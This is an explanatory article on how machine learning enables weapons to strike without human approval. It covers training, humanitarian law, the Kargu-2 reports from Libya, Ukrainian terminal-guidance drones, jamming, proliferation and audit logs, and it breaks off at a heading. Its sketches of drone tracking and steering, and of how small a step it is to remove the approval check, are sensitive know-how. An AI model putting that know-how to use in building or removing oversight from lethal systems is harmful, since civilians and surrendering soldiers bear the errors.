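# Machine learning and weapons that operate without human control

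## How machine learning lets a system act without a human

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets itself once a person has activated it. Machine learning is a way of building software in which engineers adjust the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a body of data or earn a high score, instead of writing the rules by hand. Armed forces had autonomous weapons long before they had useful machine learning. The two are combined when a learned program recognises a target in a camera image, or steers a weapon towards it, and no one has to approve the strike. States have argued about such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The news outlet Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years and left open whether any new rules would be legally binding.

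International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to all others, and places three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. The duty of distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks where they should expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must make these judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine process. If software picks the target, the difficulty is establishing when a person makes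 the judgements the law requires and what that person knows at the time.

### A written rule and a learned model

An engineer can write the firing rule for a gun that defends a ship against missiles in one line: fire if the radar shows an object closing at more than 250 metres per second on a course that ends at the ship. A person chose the 250 threshold, and a reviewer can find its faults by reading the rule. They can see that the gun won't fire at an object closing at 240, and that it might fire at a friendly jet approaching at 260. According to the ICRC, existing air defences generally run on simple rule-based software of this sort.

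Nobody knows how to write such a line for telling a military truck from a farm truck in a photograph. Even a small greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 brightness values, and the same truck produces different values at dusk, from the side or half behind a tree. Engineers therefore turn to supervised learning. They collect thousands of images, people label each one (1 for a military truck, 0 for anything else), and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an image into a score. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error over N labelled examples as small as possible:

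$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's score for the image, and $L$ measures how far the score is from the label.

To illustrate one step of the adjustment, suppose the model has only one parameter, w = 0.2, and multiplies one input by it. For one military truck the input is 2, so the score is 0.4. The label is 1, so the squared error is 0.36. A slightly larger w would reduce the error, so the training program raises w, say to 0.32. The score is now 0.64 and the squared error about 0.13. A model for recognising images may have millions of parameters, and training repeats this step many times for all of them. The program calculated 0.32 from the data, whereas an engineer chose 250 for the gun. If every military truck in the photographs stood on mud, some of the parameters may respond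 to mud. Learned systems build their own rules in this way, which makes them far less predictable than pre-programmed ones, according to *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on limits for autonomous weapons.

Labels are of little help with a task such as flying, where no one can list the right movement of the controls for every moment. Reinforcement learning puts a numerical reward in their place. What engineers train here is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, or more exactly, in the definition of *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), to the probability of choosing each available action. The program tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a reward after each step. Training then changes the policy so that the actions which led to high totals become more likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives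 the quantity that training tries to raise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

which is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ from the first step to the last, averaged over chance, when policy π picks the actions.

Designers influence the system's choices through the reward. Suppose a simulated drone earns 100 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every second in the air. A route over the hills takes 60 seconds and always succeeds, for a total of 40. A route through a valley takes 30 seconds but ends in a crash one time in five, for an average of 80 − 30 = 50. Training will favour the valley, so the drone will accept a one-in-five risk of crashing even though nobody wrote that instruction. If the designers add a penalty of 100 for a crash, the valley's average falls to 30 and training will favour the hills. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),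 an overview of the field, classes this kind of choice as maximising expected utility. Anything the designers leave out of the reward, such as the people living in the valley, has no weight in the choice.

### Autonomy and learning are separate things

A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it applies force in response to its sensors and a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. That definition includes landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles near a ship. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters, was arguably also autonomous in the Pentagon's technical sense.

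Machine learning does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A learned model may steer an aircraft, sort surveillance footage or recommend targets to an officer who then decides. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC notes that the same type of target-recognition software could either advise a person or control a weapon directly. Its role depends on what engineers connect its output to.

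Machine learning widens the range of targets that an autonomous weapon can attack. A short rule can capture the signature of a radar emitter or a fast incoming missile, but a truck on a road has no signature that simple. Armed forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against objects with simple signatures, usually where there are no civilians. According to the ICRC, the range of targets and situations is already broadening as militaries bring artificial intelligence into targeting and develop weapons that loiter over an area while searching for a target.

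### One drone, from the data to the strike

The development of a drone that searches an area for enemy armoured vehicles and dives on them begins perhaps two years before the strike. A team might gather 50,000 aerial images and write instructions for the people who will label them. Someone has to decide whether an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out tank or a tracked excavator under a tarpaulin gets a 1 or a 0, and these decisions determine what the drone will treat as a target. They are partly legal decisions about distinction, though the person making them may be a contractor with a page of guidelines.

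Training uses the labels to set the model's parameters. Testing then measures its error rates, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the drone attacks. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the model finds 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. If a fleet of these drones covers an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 1,800 cars, tractors and lorries, it will make 18 correct attacks and 18 wrong ones. A higher threshold would reduce the number of wrong attacks, but the drones would miss more armoured vehicles. Whoever sets the threshold makes a judgement about civilian harm without knowing where the drones will fly.

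The commander activates the drone by marking a box on a map, setting a time limit of forty minutes and launching it. In the thirty-first minute, the camera passes over a vehicle, the model gives it a score of 0.93, and the drone dives without a human making any decision at that moment.

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone looks at a specific vehicle at the time of the attack, and may notice that the crew is climbing out with raised hands. With an autonomous weapon, the labelling team has already decided what counts as a target, the engineers have decided how much certainty is enough, and the commander has judged before launch that the area is fit for attack. After that, nobody is in a position to check whether anything has changed. As the ICRC insists, a human still decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, but with less information. The user will probably not know which object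 will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for the whole period.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), shows how demanding this is with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus may be a lawful target when the drone is launched and a protected object when the drone arrives, although its appearance hasn't changed.

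If the decisions move to the design stage, the checks have to move there as well. The draft text that the ICRC was commenting on included such duties, among them testing weapons in realistic and variable conditions and ensuring that their functioning is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These checks may not always happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military projects that use artificial intelligence. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, some projects were at an early stage, and the officials'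 answers do not show that monitoring won't happen. But without monitoring, no one can tell whether an error rate measured on the test range still holds in the field.

### Models that stop changing and models that do not

The imaginary drone carries a frozen model, meaning that its parameters stopped changing when training ended. The drone therefore flies with the same model that the testers examined, and the same image should produce the same score during a strike as it did in the laboratory. When a frozen model surprises its users, the usual reason is that its input is unlike its training data.

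Online learning makes a system even less stable, because its parameters keep changing during use. If a reusable armed drone adjusted its model of an armoured vehicle slightly after each attack, by the tenth attack it would no longer be using the model that was tested. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC asks how the user of a weapon that learned to identify targets during use could be reasonably certain that an attack would stay within the law. IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that no one can direct at a specific military target or whose effects no one can limit as the law requires. In its position paper, the ICRC thinks this ban may well cover a weapon whose functioning changes through learning after an attack starts.

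A frozen model, which does not change during use, can raise a milder form of the same problem. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system every few months or even weeks, so that a new version replaces the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### Approval, supervision, or neither

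Whether a strike can happen without a human also depends on how an armed force chooses to run the weapon. Under human approval, the system cannot attack until a person authorises that attack, so there is no strike if the operator does nothing. Under human supervision, the system attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. With neither approval nor supervision, the system attacks by itself and no operator can prevent it. Much of the literature uses the terms human "in the loop" for approval and "on the loop" for supervision.

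The US Department of Defense uses slightly different categories in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement. The semi-autonomous category resembles human approval but is looser. A weapon that an operator sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks can be semi-autonomous even if no one approves each hit. So can a missile that locks on to its target only after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view at that point.

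The same machine can operate under different levels of human control. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", which means the operator supervises it. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which means the operator's approval is required. If both accounts are right, keeping a human in the decision depends partly on operating procedure, which an armed force can change much faster than it can build a new drone.

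A human in either position may still lack control. According to Wood and Rebera, the person may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, be too slow, or suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This is the starting point for theories of what control would require beyond a human's presence, usually called theories of meaningful human control.

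### The oversight gap

A system's oversight gap is the difference between what it can do by itself and what the people responsible for it can predict, check or stop. Machine learning adds to this gap because nobody specifies the system's behaviour line by line. A reviewer can read the rule that the ship's gun follows, but has to test the imaginary drone by showing it images and recording the scores. These tests leave out the images nobody thought to try, which are the ones that matter most.

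People will also want to know why a system made a mistake or succeeded, but nobody can tell from its parameters. Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms of this opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it but it has too many parameters and connections to work through, or the person has too little time. It is opaque in principle when no one is in a position to understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that a human can identify, or because it may rewrite its own program during operation. They think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle is more contestable, since it partly describes the current state of research, but the difference hardly matters to a commander who must decide this week whether to launch.

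Speed and distance can also prevent a human from intervening. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 600 metres per second leaves a defender ten seconds to detect it, judge the threat and respond. An operator cannot intervene when a drone is beyond the range of their radio link, even if there is plenty of time.

Opacity and autonomy are each troublesome alone, and together they are worse, for a reason that Wood and Rebera bring out with an example. Security services use an opaque model to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed man. No one could have predicted the error. But the model only advises, so an officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Now put the same model into a weapon that engages whatever it flags. The officer is gone from the sequence. The users cannot make up for the loss by restricting where or when they deploy the weapon,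 because they do not know which mistakes to guard against. People can contain an error by foreseeing it or by catching it. Opacity weakens their foresight, and autonomy removes the person who would have caught what they failed to foresee. In invented numbers: if the model wrongly flags one person in a hundred, and the officer catches nine errors in ten, one person in a thousand is at risk. Without the officer it is one in a hundred. (An officer with automation bias lies somewhere in between.)

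Landmines show that an autonomous weapon can be dangerous without being opaque. They are fully autonomous, and anyone can learn what sets them off, but they have done terrible harm to civilians because knowing the trigger does not tell anyone who will step on it. *CCW GGE.1 2019 WP.7* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. All autonomous systems are unpredictable in a broad sense, because the environment triggers them. Machine learning adds a narrower kind, in the process by which the system functions, so an autonomous weapon that uses it is unpredictable in both senses.

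Sources disagree about how much this matters. The ICRC regards the use of a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing", and wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have sound judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. Much depends on whether a system must be explainable to be predictable, which is not always the case. A model that has made the right call in 9,990 of 10,000 realistic trials is fairly predictable even if no one can say how it works. The working paper partly supports this, since it says that limits on the task, the environment, the area and the duration can make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. But a trial record is a reliable guide only to conditions like those of the trials. A commander can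 infer little about how a model will perform in a town from its error rate on desert roads, and if the model is opaque, no one can say beforehand which differences between the two will matter.

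## Drones that finish an attack without an operator: Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using a camera and a machine-learning model. Its maker, the Turkish company STM, sells it as a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until a target appears. After UN investigators wrote about it in 2021, it became the best-known possible example of an autonomous weapon that has attacked people, although many readers concluded more than the investigators' findings support.

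In April 2019 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government air defences, drones and military advisers despite a UN arms embargo, and on 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the embargo, reported that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. The panel added that the programming of these autonomous systems let them attack without "data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

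### What the Panel established about the Kargu-2

The Panel established that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo. According to its table of violations, it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The Panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without an operator. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out a particular attack, and a drone that does not require a link to its operator may still have one. The passage gives no date, place or number for attacks by Kargu-2s.

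Experts drew different conclusions from the Panel's wording. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for students of IHL, reprints an article from The Verge for which the journalist James Vincent interviewed some of them. The analyst Zak Kallenborn thought the Panel had "heavily" implied that machine learning was at work in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, stayed closer to the text. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that nobody necessarily knew whether it had.

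It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 hit anyone. Vincent took the Panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. But in the Panel's paragraph, those words directly follow a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, and the same sentence then describes how their crews used them to avoid jamming. "Casualties" most naturally refers to the Pantsirs. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also firing in the battle, as McDonald pointed out, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to one type of weapon. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu likewise found no definite statement by the Panel that unsupervised drones had killed people.

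The sourcing is also weak. According to Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. But the footnote comes at the end of a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's own drones, so it may not cover the Kargu-2.

Turkey and the manufacturer both rejected the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also reported the company's denial. İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. Even if that is accurate, it does not show how Libyan units used the drones that Turkey gave them. STM had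 advertised the Kargu-2's on-board machine learning as effective against vehicles and persons. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats contractors' boasts about artificial intelligence and the denials of states that want to hide an autonomous weapon as equally unreliable.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign went further than the Panel, writing in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons there. The campaign is right if "autonomous weapon" means any weapon that can attack without a link to its operator, but the evidence does not show that a weapon did so in Libya.

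Nasu considers the dispute over the first death misguided and asks instead whether commanders could use such a drone lawfully. He argues that they could if they sent it only to places where they expected no civilians and had taken every feasible precaution to make sure of it. They would not then need a person to judge each target at the moment of the strike. But he notes that even where there are no civilians, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A camera may detect that one soldier has dropped his rifle but miss that another is unconscious or too badly hurt to drop his. A commander who knows this and launches the drone anyway may in effect be ordering that no one be spared, which the law forbids. The objection is especially strong in Libya because retreating soldiers are the most likely to be wounded or ready to surrender.

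### How terminal guidance works

Whether the Kargu-2s count as autonomous weapons depends largely on what their software did. UNIDIR argues that if they merely locked on to targets and followed them with their cameras, they were much like heat-seeking missiles. If they could tell many kinds of target apart and carry out the whole attack, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover them. UNIDIR suspects that their capabilities were somewhere in between.

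The war in Ukraine offers better evidence. Attack drones there use artificial intelligence mainly to lock onto a target and follow it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most detailed account and draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The drone is usually a first-person-view (FPV) model, a small quadcopter that its operator steers using live video from its camera. Companies sell a module for these drones, a compact chip with software and sometimes its own camera, that lets the drone fly the last part of an attack alone. Engineers call this terminal guidance.

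As in any other attack, the operator flies the drone towards the front, sees a vehicle on the video and decides to attack it. They then mark the vehicle on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image.

From then on the software looks for that patch in every new frame. A simple comparison of pixels would soon fail, because the vehicle grows as the drone approaches and looks different from each angle. A typical tracker therefore uses a learned function φ that converts a patch into a list of numbers, and training has adjusted φ so that two views of the same object produce similar lists. If $z$ is the stored patch, $x_t$ the new frame and $R_t$ the part of the frame around the vehicle's last position, the tracker chooses the position

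$$p_t = \arg\max_{p \in R_t}\ s\big(\phi(z),\ \phi(x_t, p)\big)$$

where $s$ measures how similar the two lists are. A tracker of this kind needs no idea of what it is following. It would follow a school bus as readily as a tank, and the judgement that the object is a tank is entirely the operator's.

Steering is simple by comparison. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 64 degrees, so each pixel covers a tenth of a degree. A vehicle 80 pixels to the right of the centre is then about 8 degrees to the right of the drone's course, and the drone turns right until the vehicle is centred. It repeats this many times a second until it reaches the target.

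When a jammer cuts the radio link, the operator loses the video and an ordinary FPV drone drifts or crashes. A drone with terminal guidance can still strike if the operator has already marked a target, because its camera, its chip and the stored image of the target are on board. Ukrainian troops already use software that covers the last few hundred metres in this way, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Jamming still stops the attack if it starts before the operator marks a target, so the BBC's claim that such a drone is impossible to jam is true only of the radio link after that point. Smoke or a similar vehicle alongside can also mislead the tracker.

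The operator has approved this particular strike, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon for the purposes of most rules. The US directive on autonomy in weapons would probably class it as semi-autonomous. CSIS reports that operators can override the autonomous functions. This requires a working link, but the main reason to fit terminal guidance is that the link often fails. Once it does, nobody can call off the attack. CSIS also reports that the range at which Ukrainian software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers those distances in 12, 40 and 80 seconds. Within 80 seconds, a crew can climb out and surrender, or an ambulance can pull up beside them.

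### When the software also finds the target

A tracker starts with an object that a person has marked. To find objects itself, the drone needs a recognition model, which scans each frame, draws boxes around whatever resembles its training examples, and gives each box a label and a score. The drone can send these boxes to an operator, who picks one, or it can apply a rule, such as attacking the highest-scoring tank, and pass that box directly to the tracker. From then on, the attack is technically identical to one in which the operator picked the target.

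| Arrangement | Who finds the target | Who chooses it | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | Operator | Operator | The attack normally fails |
| Terminal guidance | Operator | Operator | The strike continues if the drone has locked on |
| Recognition with human approval | Software | Operator | No strike before approval; afterwards it continues |
| Recognition without approval | Software | Software | The drone can still search, choose and strike |

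With terminal guidance, the operator has seen the specific target, such as a truck on a road. If the software chooses the target, the operator has marked out only an area to search, like the commander who drew a box on a map for the imaginary drone. A tracker's error usually sends the drone to something close to a target that a person has judged, while a recognition model's error can send it to something no one has judged, anywhere in the search area. Recognition models are also prone to errors when conditions differ from those they were trained on.

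Moving from the third row to the fourth takes little engineering. The recognition model, tracker, camera and airframe stay the same, and the programmer removes the condition that the drone must wait for a person to confirm the target. An armed force could also keep that condition but have the software treat ten seconds without a reply as confirmation. The operator would then supervise attacks instead of approving them, and could do neither if the link were jammed.

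CSIS found that Ukraine's systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own, and that people still decide whether to engage. The term "autonomous" can mislead, because Ukraine has no legal definition of it and its forces often apply it to any unmanned vehicle. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated the machines by remote control throughout.

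How long this will last is uncertain. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed want as much autonomy as is useful, with humans deciding only whether to engage. CSIS says this role could later shift towards higher-level supervision, with people still in control of the system. The BBC reports that the present systems are expected to develop into weapons that find and destroy targets on their own once a soldier has pressed a button.

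### How many there are and how often they hit

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones enhanced with artificial intelligence (AI), equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Accounts of a war between thinking machines were therefore greatly exaggerated, at least for 2024. CSIS describes official efforts to speed up the purchase of the AI modules, so the share has probably risen since.

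Two published estimates of the effect on accuracy disagree about the starting point. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, gives an increase from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent for FPV drones with artificial intelligence. The success rate therefore rises by a factor of at least 3.5 on CSIS's figures, but only 1.6 to 2.7 on Kirichenko's. Both may be right about different operators, since a novice flying into heavy jamming will miss far more often than a veteran on a quiet sector.

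CSIS also says that one or two guided drones can now do the work of eight or nine, and this agrees with its hit rates. If each unguided drone succeeds 15 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of nine succeeds is

$$1 - 0.85^{9} \approx 0.77$$

which is about the same as the chance of success for a single guided drone at 75 per cent. An army could pay five times as much for the guided drone and get the same number of hits for its money.

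These figures deserve some caution because CSIS relied on interviews with people who make and use the systems, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting good results. The figures are better read as practitioners' estimates than as the results of a trial comparing similar drones with and without the module. The standard for success is also loose, since according to CSIS Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a chosen point on the target. Most importantly for the question of control, a hit rate measures only how often drones reached their targets, not whether those targets were lawful or what the 20 or 30 per cent of attacks that failed hit instead.

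Russia is also developing such systems. Kirichenko places both countries at the forefront and says both are building AI-powered targeting. However, the purchase figures and CSIS's hit rates describe the Ukrainian side and may not hold for Russian drones.

Both armies have data for training these systems, because every FPV flight produces video and flight data. Kirichenko describes the war as an extensive source of such data. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) says the same of both sides, with evident dismay, and describes the recordings as a step towards autonomous weapons that attack in swarms. Ukrainian companies train their models on recordings from their battlefield operations and on pictures from social media. According to CSIS, the military can also select relevant parts of the defence ministry's much larger collection and let companies train on them in a protected environment, so that the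 data stays under military control.

These sources are biased toward military equipment, because that is mostly what drone crews attack and film. A model also needs plenty of footage of tractors, ambulances and civilian cars to learn what it should leave alone. The bias would become a serious problem only if no operator were checking each box on the screen.

### Why jamming, staff shortages and cheap chips favour autonomy

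A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that connect the drone with its operator. Jamming from near the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because radio signals in open space weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer only 500 metres, the jammer is 20 times closer, and with equally powerful transmitters the drone receives the noise 400 times more strongly than the commands. Manual control is therefore weakest at the end of the attack, when the operator needs it most. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the operator's commands.

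Stronger jamming creates pressure to give drones more autonomy. Suppose the tracker can lock on at 1 kilometre from the target, but jammers block the link within 3 kilometres. The operator loses the picture before the target can be marked, so terminal guidance is useless. The attacker can extend the range of the lock, find another way to keep the link open, or let the drone search for a target by itself. The third option is tempting because it works however far the jammers reach. Jamming doesn't make it the only option, though, because both armies also fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers can't affect the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact, although the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

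Ukraine is also short of people. According to CSIS, the central aim of the Ukrainian military, which faces a much larger Russian force and has little time to train recruits, is to remove soldiers from direct combat. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes extensive practice, and tired or frightened operators miss. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so many more people can do the job. However, someone trained for half an hour can lock on to a target but has hardly had time to learn when the lock is likely to fail. That operator still approves the strike, but may understand very little about the drone that will carry it out.

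The cost of computing used to limit these drones, since a drone that destroys itself cannot carry an expensive computer. Ukrainian engineers solved this with compact models, trained on small datasets for a narrow purpose, that run on cheap chips with little computing power. A company can retrain such a model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys, and CSIS stresses that recognition models need a constant supply of fresh battlefield data to remain accurate. But fast, frequent retraining leaves reviewers little time, which is the problem Wood and Rebera raised.

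Despite these pressures, Ukraine does not yet have a fully autonomous drone force, mainly because the technology is not ready, according to CSIS. Sensors fail in harsh weather, and software has trouble with targets that are camouflaged or moving fast. Drones that coordinate an attack among themselves exist only in small experiments. Engineers are working to remove each of these obstacles, so these limits may not last.

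### Why the software spreads

Older guided weapons were difficult to copy because they needed special seekers, precise manufacturing and years of testing. The Ukrainian modules have few of these barriers. According to CSIS, engineers build them on open-source computer vision software, which anyone can download and change, and design each module to fit many platforms, from small FPV drones to long-range drones and gun turrets on ground robots. A country that already has drones needs only the module to give them terminal guidance. An adversary can replicate the hardware within weeks and can use a captured module as a model.

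Ukraine tries to slow this down by encrypting the software on board, so that anyone who captures a chip cannot read the program. According to CSIS, this considerably delays the development of equivalent systems. But a competent team can still write its own program using the same idea and open-source components.

Tracking software will spread faster than models that find targets by themselves. A tracker follows whatever the operator marks, so a group that wants terminal guidance doesn't need to collect pictures of enemy tanks. A recognition model has to be trained on such pictures, taken from the air and in suitable terrain. Social media provides some of them, and the war adds more every day, but a small group would struggle to match a defence ministry's collection. A careless group could still use a poor model.

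UNIDIR is worried because it expects the first users of autonomous weapons to be those who will accept an unreliable weapon and care little about the people it harms by mistake, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in the technology. Ukraine only partly fits this prediction. It adopted imperfect systems early because it was fighting for survival, but it kept people in charge of the decision to engage. Libya is the more worrying precedent. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed repeated deliveries to both sides that violated the arms embargo, including air defences for Haftar's forces, which were fighting the recognised government. An embargo that failed to keep out truck-mounted missile systems has little chance of stopping software that fits on a memory card.

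Meanwhile, manufacturers are offering more autonomy. In July 2025, during an arms fair in Istanbul, STM (2025) released a film in which six Kargu drones fly in formation and attack together. The company calls the flight autonomous and the targets "designated", which suggests that someone chose them beforehand, though viewers cannot tell from the film who did so or how.

### Telling whether a human approved the strike

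Anyone who tried to enforce a rule against autonomous attacks would face the same difficulty. Kallenborn told The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints, that a Kargu-2 in autonomous use looks exactly like one under manual control, because autonomy is a matter of programming. A nearby radio receiver might detect that the drone was exchanging no signals with an operator, but this would not show that the drone had chosen its own target, because a person can choose the target of a drone with terminal guidance before a jammer cuts its link.

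Wreckage may not show whether a drone attacked without an operator's approval. Investigators can often identify a weapon from its remains, and the Panel used pictures of wreckage to identify one of the systems on its list with more than 80 per cent confidence. But a drone that needs approval would have the same camera and chip as one that does not. The difference is in the software, and the explosion may have destroyed the memory that stored it. If the memory survives, the encryption that protects it from rivals will also prevent inspectors from reading it. Even someone who can read the program may find only that it allows both modes, with no record of which was used. UNIDIR concludes that examining the inside of a weapon will not always show what it can do, and that this could undermine any rule whose application depends on a broad definition of autonomy.

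Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would rather discuss what particular systems do, and how, than debate definitions. That would help rule-makers, because "no strike without a person's approval of that target" is clearer than "no autonomous weapons". Inspectors would still have to find out whether a person had approved the target.

A tamper-resistant log could supply that evidence. The control system would write down each step of an attack: the launch, the software version, the image of the target, the operator's approval and the time. To prevent anyone from quietly changing an entry later, it would compute a short digital fingerprint of each record $r_t$ together with the fingerprint before it:

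$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, r_t)$$

Any change to a record changes the result of $H$, and nobody can practically find a different record with the same result. Altering the approval in step 5 would therefore change the fingerprints of step 5 and every later step. If the armed force deposits the last fingerprint with an outside body on the day of the attack, it can keep the records secret. In an investigation, it would hand over the records, and the investigators would recompute the chain and compare the last fingerprint with the deposited one. A mismatch would mean that someone had changed the records.

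This could work fairly well with terminal guidance, because the operator chooses the target before the link fails, so the ground station can store the image and the approval even though the drone blows itself up. When a drone searches alone, the most important records are created on board after the link is lost, and they are likely to be destroyed with the drone. The log on the ground would then end with the launch. That might suggest that no one approved the target, but the armed force could answer that the approval was lost in the jamming.

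The fingerprints also protect only what has been entered in the log, so if the software writes "approved" by itself, the chain will preserve a false record. To prevent this, designers could place a secret key inside the operator's console, so that only a physical action there produces a valid approval. Inspectors would then have to trust the console, its makers and whoever holds the keys, and they would need some assurance that the drone carried the declared software and not a version without logging. States that guard their targeting data closely may refuse the access these checks require, and armed groups that assemble their drones from open-source parts will leave the log out.

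If all of this works and the records are complete and genuine, they would prove that a person pressed a button at 14:06:31 while a certain image was on the screen. Investigators could check whether the image showed a military vehicle and how many seconds the operator spent on it, but they could not determine what the operator understood or whether the operator would also have approved a different recommendation from the software.

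## Target recognition that fails outside its training data: a US Air Force test

A weapon that chooses its own targets depends on its recognition model, which can fail badly. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described such a failure in an experimental program that looked for missiles in sensor data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest on 13 December, gives his account. The program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view. The Air Force then had it find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time",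 yet its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson attributed the errors to the training data rather than the algorithm.

These are rounded figures from a general's spoken remarks. Defense One does not give the number of images or explain what counted as a correct answer. The 90 per cent could be the program's average score, or it could mean that nine answers in ten came with a high score. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so Simpson's account does not show which change caused the failure. The test is also almost five years old, and researchers have since measured the same kind of failure under better conditions.

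### Why a new view can defeat a model

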